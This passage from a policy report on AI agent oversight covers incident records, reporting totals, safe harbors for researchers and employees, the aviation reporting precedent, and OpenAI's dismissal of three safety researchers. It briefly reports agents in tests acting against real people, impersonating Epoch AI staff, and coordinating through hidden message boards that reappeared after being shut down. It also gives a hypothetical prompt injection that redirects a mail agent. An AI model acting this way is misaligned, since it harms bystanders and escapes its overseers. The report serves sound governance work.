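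Existing incident reporting forms differ even on simpler matters. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compared reporting frameworks from the European Commission, the OECD (an intergovernmental economic body) and a research center at Georgetown University. The Commission's form asks for an incident's end date but doesn't specify whether that means the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The forms also differ because there is no agreement on whether a report should explain the cause of an incident or just help someone decide which cases to investigate.

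### A minimal record, tested on one mistake

A short record can do only the second of those jobs, but many companies could fill one in. The version below draws on the last three papers. In the invented case, the electricity supplier's mail agent records a move for the wrong one of two customers with the same surname, and that customer loses her electricity two weeks later.

| Field | Entry in the invented case | Who knows |
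|---|---|---|
| Case number and reporter | Case 17, from the deployer | Supplier |
| Setting (customer work, internal use, testing or training) | Customer work | Supplier |
| Dates of the action, discovery and repair, marked exact or estimated | April 20, May 4 and May 5, all exact | Supplier |
| Product and model versions, and the last change | Product 3.2; new model on April 11 | Agent vendor |
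| Task, and on whose authority | Record a move, as the supplier | Supplier |
| Tools available and tools used | Database and browser; both used | Agent vendor |
| Approval required and given | None required | Supplier |
| Type of failure, from a fixed list | Right action, wrong person | Supplier |
| Harm, and whether anyone could undo it | One home without power for a day; undone | Supplier |
| How somebody noticed | Complaint from the person affected | Supplier |
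| Second record that confirms it | The form the agent filed | Grid operator |
| Evidence kept, where, and until when | Transcript, at the vendor, until November 4 | Agent vendor |

The supplier needs the agent vendor's help to complete three fields of the record and the grid operator's help to complete one. The vendor's three fields may stay blank unless the contract requires the vendor to help. The case number lets the vendor and the grid operator add to the same file, so that nobody counts one mistake as three.

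If forty suppliers filed records like this one, whoever collected them could see that the "wrong person" failures began soon after the new model arrived on April 11. The records would show which transcripts to request, and that the request had to arrive before November, but they wouldn't prove that the model was responsible. Only the transcript could show whether the agent had noticed both customers and guessed, or had never seen the second name.

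In a small town, the date of a power cut could identify the household even without names, so the supplier should keep the exact dates and share only the month.

A more serious weakness is that the record exists only because somebody complained. If the customer who lost power had called the grid operator and had it restored, the supplier might never have heard about the mistake. Relying on people to report problems isn't unusual. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

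### Why the totals have to come with the incidents

Each company would therefore also need to report, perhaps every three months, how many tasks its agents did, how many of those it checked, how it chose which ones to check, and how many failures it confirmed. Companies could break these totals down by setting and type of task. If one faulty update misdirected 300 forms, the company would file one incident record and count 300 failed tasks in its totals.

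Suppose one supplier checks all 60,000 of its agent's address changes and finds 12 mistakes, while another checks a random 2,000 out of 40,000 and finds three. The second agent appears to make mistakes about seven times as often, but a regulator that saw only the incident records would probably investigate the first supplier. That would teach both companies that they are less likely to be investigated if they check less.

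### Cost, gaming, surveillance and local agents

Small companies could reasonably object to the cost, though the totals needn't be expensive to produce. If a clerk at the supplier compared 100 randomly chosen address changes a month with the customers' emails, at two minutes each, the work would take a little over three hours. Fuller logs cost more to store and analyze, so *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests reserving the strictest measures for riskier uses, and possibly for businesses above a certain size. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor, which is an argument for paying for the analysis with public money or with fees that companies can't withhold.

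Companies may also learn to improve the figures without improving their agents. A metric that a developer uses to run its business is fairly reliable because the developer would hurt itself by distorting it, but it becomes less reliable once a regulator starts judging the company by it. To test how well a supplier finds its agent's mistakes, an inspector could slip 50 known mistakes into the records that the supplier's clerk examines. If the clerk found 25, the regulator would know to roughly double the supplier's count. The regulator could also compare the totals with complaints to grid operators. Neither check would stop a determined fraud, but both would make it harder for a company to report few mistakes simply because it didn't look for them.

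State surveillance is a harder problem. If people use agents to shop, write letters and manage their finances, a log of the agent's actions also records much of their private lives. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom, especially as politics in many places becomes more authoritarian. They mention the option of monitoring only businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. Governments could also receive only totals and short incident records, with independent approval required for anything that identifies a person. These limits would work as long as the government respected them. But a system that can deliver full transcripts to the authorities could outlast the rules on when they may request them, so it is safer to leave transcripts with their holders than to build a permanent connection to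 them.

Most of these designs would not cover agents that people run on their own computers. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that cloud companies could ask customers with very large workloads whether they were running agents and what records they kept, and that banks could refuse agents without an identifier. But an agent can use an ordinary browser and pass for a human. If services accepted only agents from approved companies, people might also have to use products that served them badly. In response, the paper proposes free, open tools that let anyone label an agent. It cites Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that helped make secure web connections common by giving away the certificates they require.

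That would help honest users but not catch dishonest ones. If someone runs a private agent on a home computer, the person the agent harmed may hold the only available record. Victims as well as companies should therefore be able to file the minimal record, even if they can fill in only the date, the harm and what they saw.

### Which of these has anyone tried?

Companies that run agents already keep logs and monitor the agents' actions, but mainly for their own use. China's national register is the most ambitious attempt to give agents identifiers, but registration is voluntary. Users have donated chatbot conversations on a large scale, though few of those involve agents doing real work. Anthropic has published summary statistics on customers' agents, but nobody outside the company can check them.

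In August 2024, Nicholas knew of no AI company that had shared usage data with outside researchers. OpenAI has since shown METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts, all from a test. The EU's AI Office has formally asked developers how they monitor the use of their models, but this is much less than receiving regular figures. There is no public sign that any developer has given a regulator access to its live metrics, or that agents have begun reporting on one another.

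Incident files are the furthest along in design, with templates from several official bodies. However, Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for near misses, and the reporting laws now in force don't require the total number of tasks to be reported.

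## Would safe harbors bring more evidence out?

Every design for sharing telemetry depends on somebody being willing to test an agent or admit to a failure, and the people best placed to do so can be punished for it. A safe harbor is a promise, in law or in a contract, not to punish people who test or report in good faith. Outside researchers, companies and employees could all benefit from one, but they face different punishments, so no single promise would cover all three.

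### Outside researchers

To find out whether a model will help with something dangerous, a researcher has to try to make it do so, but developers' terms of service often forbid that. Shayne Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside safety research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by members of the same team, notes, for example, that researchers were not allowed to bypass the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to US national security. A developer can close the account of anyone who breaks its terms, and nobody can study these products without an account.

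Researchers also have to worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law that makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorization and lets victims sue. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act over good-faith security research, meaning tests that look for security flaws and are designed to avoid harm. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that sue. It also may not cover research on an agent's ordinary mistakes, since those aren't security flaws.

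The other law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office reviews exceptions every three years and already allows much security research. In 2024 researchers asked for an exception for studies of bias and other harmful behavior in AI models, and the Justice Department's computer crime section supported them. The Office recommended against it that October. It accepted that the research was important but thought the obstacles came mainly from companies' terms and account closures, not from copyright law. The refusal didn't make the research illegal, but it left researchers dependent on the companies' goodwill, which they had complained about.

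In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter by Longpre and colleagues asking for a safe harbor. Their paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, divides the request into a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal one, a developer would agree not to sue over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. The technical one would protect researchers' accounts, for example by letting a university vouch for researchers in advance or by giving them a proper appeal after a suspension.

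Developers have reason to fear that anyone caught misusing a model will claim to be a researcher. Disclosure rules help developers distinguish researchers from misusers, because a person who promptly reported a flaw and kept no private data has behaved differently from one who sold it.

Some AI companies had already promised not to sue people who found ordinary security flaws, and OpenAI extended its promise to some safety research after seeing a draft of the safe harbor proposal, though the scope remained unclear. In February 2025, Stanford HAI found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, even though many had promised the White House in 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

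*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) goes further and addresses what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. It proposes a standard report form, disclosure programs with legal protections that cover more than security research, and a shared center that passes each report to every company it concerns. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed.

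### Testing an agent that can reach other people

A developer can waive only its own rights. Suppose a researcher emails the electricity supplier's mail agent a hidden instruction to move a different customer. The model's developer might have agreed not to sue, but the supplier owns the database, another company sells the agent, and the form goes to the grid operator. Any of those three could object, and the household that loses its power did not consent to the test.

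Security researchers usually agree on a scope, a list of systems that the owner allows them to attack. Tests of AI agents are harder to keep within scope because an agent decides for itself how to carry out a task. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test, agents with open internet access acted against real people and organizations. Agents also impersonated Epoch AI's staff during a test. A law that excused every test done in good faith would leave such bystanders without a remedy, even though they bore the risk of a test whose results went to someone else.

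A narrower arrangement could work. The supplier could invite the researcher to test a copy of its agent with invented customers, block the copy from submitting real forms, and name someone who can stop the test. The researcher would promise to report and help repair any damage that still occurs. This would be much safer, but because the evidence would come from testing rather than deployment, it could show that a hidden instruction works without showing how often real customers' agents follow one.

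Some outside research needs much less protection. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on urlquery.net read records that were already public, so they didn't have to provoke an agent or enter anyone's system.

### Aviation's bargain with pilots

The best-known model for protecting people who report their own mistakes is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots didn't receive the warning.

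The Federal Aviation Administration began a reporting program in 1975. NASA took over the collection of reports the next year because pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licenses. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all report to NASA, which can't punish them. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the public database.

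The FAA cannot use a report to punish the person who filed it. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, such as from radar, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported to NASA within 10 days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and it doesn't apply to anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities.

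NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, and roughly 100,000 a year in recent years. It uses them to warn airlines and airports about hazards such as confusing procedures. People in aviation will evidently describe their own mistakes on these terms. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but it is hard to tell how much the reports contributed, because airlines also got better aircraft, training and collision warnings. NASA cautions that because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports on a problem doesn't show how common it is. A similar reporting system for AI agents would have the same limitation.

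### Would it work for AI companies?

GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbors to encourage candid, early reporting by developers. A trial makes sense because the NASA system protects individuals, while a company would usually be the one reporting an agent's failure. An FAA program for airlines is a closer precedent. Under that program, an airline can avoid a fine for an inadvertent violation if it stops the violation, reports it promptly and before the agency finds out, and adopts a lasting fix.

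*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. The deposit gives developers a reason to keep reporting after the publicity from joining has faded, but somebody has to judge whether a year without reports means that nothing happened or that the developer stopped reporting.

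A safe harbor also needs a clear definition of what it covers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts near misses as incidents, but notes that experts had not agreed on a definition by July 2025. A company lawyer won't advise reporting a near miss if an official might later decide that the safe harbor doesn't cover it.

The United States has no obvious equivalent of NASA for AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has the expertise and doesn't regulate anyone, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, where all three main bills before Congress would put a new AI regulator. Companies might not trust an office in the same department as the regulator that could punish them.

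Another difference from aviation is that pilots know radar may have recorded their mistake. An AI developer is often the only holder of the transcript, so it may expect to get away with silence. Let L be the penalty for an incident, R the other costs of reporting it (such as bad publicity), s the share of the penalty that a safe harbor waives, and p the chance that somebody finds out if the company says nothing. On average, silence costs pL and reporting costs R + (1 − s)L. A company that cared only about money would report if:

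p > R/L + (1 − s)

The table shows how likely discovery must be for reporting an incident to cost a company less than hiding it. It uses an invented penalty of $10 million and other costs of $1 million. The last column assumes a law that doubles the penalty for hidden incidents.

| Share of penalty waived | Same penalty if hidden | Double penalty if hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reporting never pays | 55% |
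| Half | 60% | 30% |
| All | 10% | 5% |

A full waiver and a heavier penalty for hiding an incident each make a large difference. But a company that puts its chance of being found out at 2% would stay silent in every case in the table. Agent identifiers, outside searches and rules on preserving evidence would all raise that chance and so make a safe harbor work better.

Real companies also care about their reputations and what their staff think of them. Anthropic quickly published its first three break-ins without any promise of immunity, even though two of the victims hadn't noticed.

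### Employees

Employees often know things that are missing from the logs, such as who dismissed an alarm and why. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) takes an example from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, which grew out of a test. Weeks before the attack, security staff had found agents using a shared software service as a message board and advised that the test didn't need to stop. When the agents later disrupted the service, the people leading the response didn't know about the message board. They fixed the flaw they had found, the tests resumed, and the agents set up another board.

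Nobody in that account needed protection, because the information just failed to reach the right colleagues. In other cases, employees have said they were afraid to speak. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they offered few details, which makes their concerns hard to assess but is also what we would expect if the agreements worked. In June 2026, a former xAI engineer sued the company in California, claiming it fired him for repeatedly warning about the safety and bias of its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

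California's SB 53, whose reporting rules cover only severe incidents, also protects some whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not retaliate against an employee who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents are protected. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act, but not reports to outside evaluators or journalists.

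SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, but most of the people who see deployed agents fail work for other companies. The law would not help a clerk at the electricity supplier who noticed that the mail agent kept moving the wrong customers.

The European Union's whistleblower rules cover a wider group, including contractors and former staff, and the EU's AI Office has had an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. But those rules concern breaches of the law, and many agent failures aren't illegal.

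### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported on October 1 that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the two organizations that OpenAI had invited to investigate. Wang was a program manager.

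OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it didn't link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a later company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI hasn't published the specific reasons.

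Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had some reason to worry about leaks.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department never finished removing it after she asked. Balesni worked with other companies on making sure AI models can still be monitored, and the three researchers' joint letter says he removed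 sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

In a letter described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), 20 House Democrats add that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research. Greenblatt was one of the three outsiders who investigated the attack. The chats were set to delete messages automatically, which is a common privacy setting but also destroyed the evidence that could have shown which side was right.

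The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. No sensible safe harbor would have protected the three if they shared model designs, but a written one might have protected Korbak if he lost his job for answering METR's questions too freely. OpenAI could have agreed with METR in advance on which subjects staff could discuss and through which channels, and promised not to discipline anyone who kept to the agreement. The agreement would also have protected OpenAI, because it could have pointed to the rule that somebody broke.

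Without a clear rule or a public explanation, other employees have to guess what is safe to say. In their letter, the three researchers say current staff are afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, but such fear is plausible whichever account is true. OpenAI may have good reasons not to explain itself, since the details could reveal the secrets it was trying to protect. An independent person with access to the evidence, such as a judge or an agreed arbitrator, could decide the case without making those details public.

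### Can a company buy protection with a report?

The main objection to a safe harbor for companies is that it lets them avoid punishment for misconduct by reporting it. In March 2007, for example, Southwest Airlines used the FAA's disclosure program to report that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes. It then kept flying the planes for about a week, on 1,451 flights, with an FAA supervisor's knowledge. Two FAA inspectors reported this to Congress, and in 2008 the agency proposed a $10.2 million fine. The disclosure program had conditions to prevent such abuse, but the supervisor didn't enforce them.

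Immunity can also keep some evidence from coming out. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack could force OpenAI to hand over internal documents. If an early report had earned the company full immunity from the state, there would be no lawsuit. In its comments on a proposed framework for testing frontier models, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly treats liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for the framework's other obligations.

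Supporters can answer much of this by limiting what the immunity covers. A law could bar plaintiffs from using the report itself in court but still give the court access to the logs and emails behind it. The company could then write a candid report without handing plaintiffs their strongest evidence, and victims could still sue over the harm. The 2015 cybersecurity law is similar in that it protects companies for sharing a warning but not for the carelessness the warning reveals. However, a plaintiff's lawyer could still learn from a candid report where to look, so companies may want more protection before they talk.

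Lawmakers could also exclude reckless conduct from the safe harbor. The House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, says that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly defended the pace of testing as necessary to meet release dates. If this is true, a court might well call the conduct reckless. But a company is unlikely to mention an ignored warning in its own report, and the House Democrats complain that OpenAI left these warnings out of an earlier reply to them. The exclusion would therefore depend on employees who feel able to speak up, as the Southwest case depended on the two inspectors.

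Late or partial reports could lose protection too. OpenAI's slow confirmation of its agents' use of the German wiki would fail almost any test of promptness. Anthropic's July report is a harder case because it came quickly but was incomplete and partly wrong. A reasonable compromise would protect a quick first report if the company corrects it as it learns more, so that companies don't wait until they are certain before reporting. To discourage vague reports, the company would lose that protection if investigators show that it left out something it knew.

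### Why a willing witness isn't enough

These promises could get more people to describe what they saw, but they wouldn't give anyone the logs. Korbak could explain OpenAI's systems to METR, but the investigators still relied on the company to hand over the transcripts. Even with full legal protection, a researcher who tests an agent from outside sees what it does but usually not the instructions or reasoning behind it. A company may also want to report a failure after it has deleted the records of the run under its retention policy.

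Even with a safe harbor, a company can also penalize outside investigators by not inviting them back. Singh argues that evaluators' access has to be protected even when their conclusions are unwelcome. That requires a right to enter or a contract the company can't cancel over a bad report, since a promise not to sue doesn't give investigators access.

With good protection, the clerk at the electricity supplier might tell a regulator that the mail agent keeps moving the wrong customers and name the company that sells it. The regulator would then know whose transcripts to ask for, but would still need the power to demand them.
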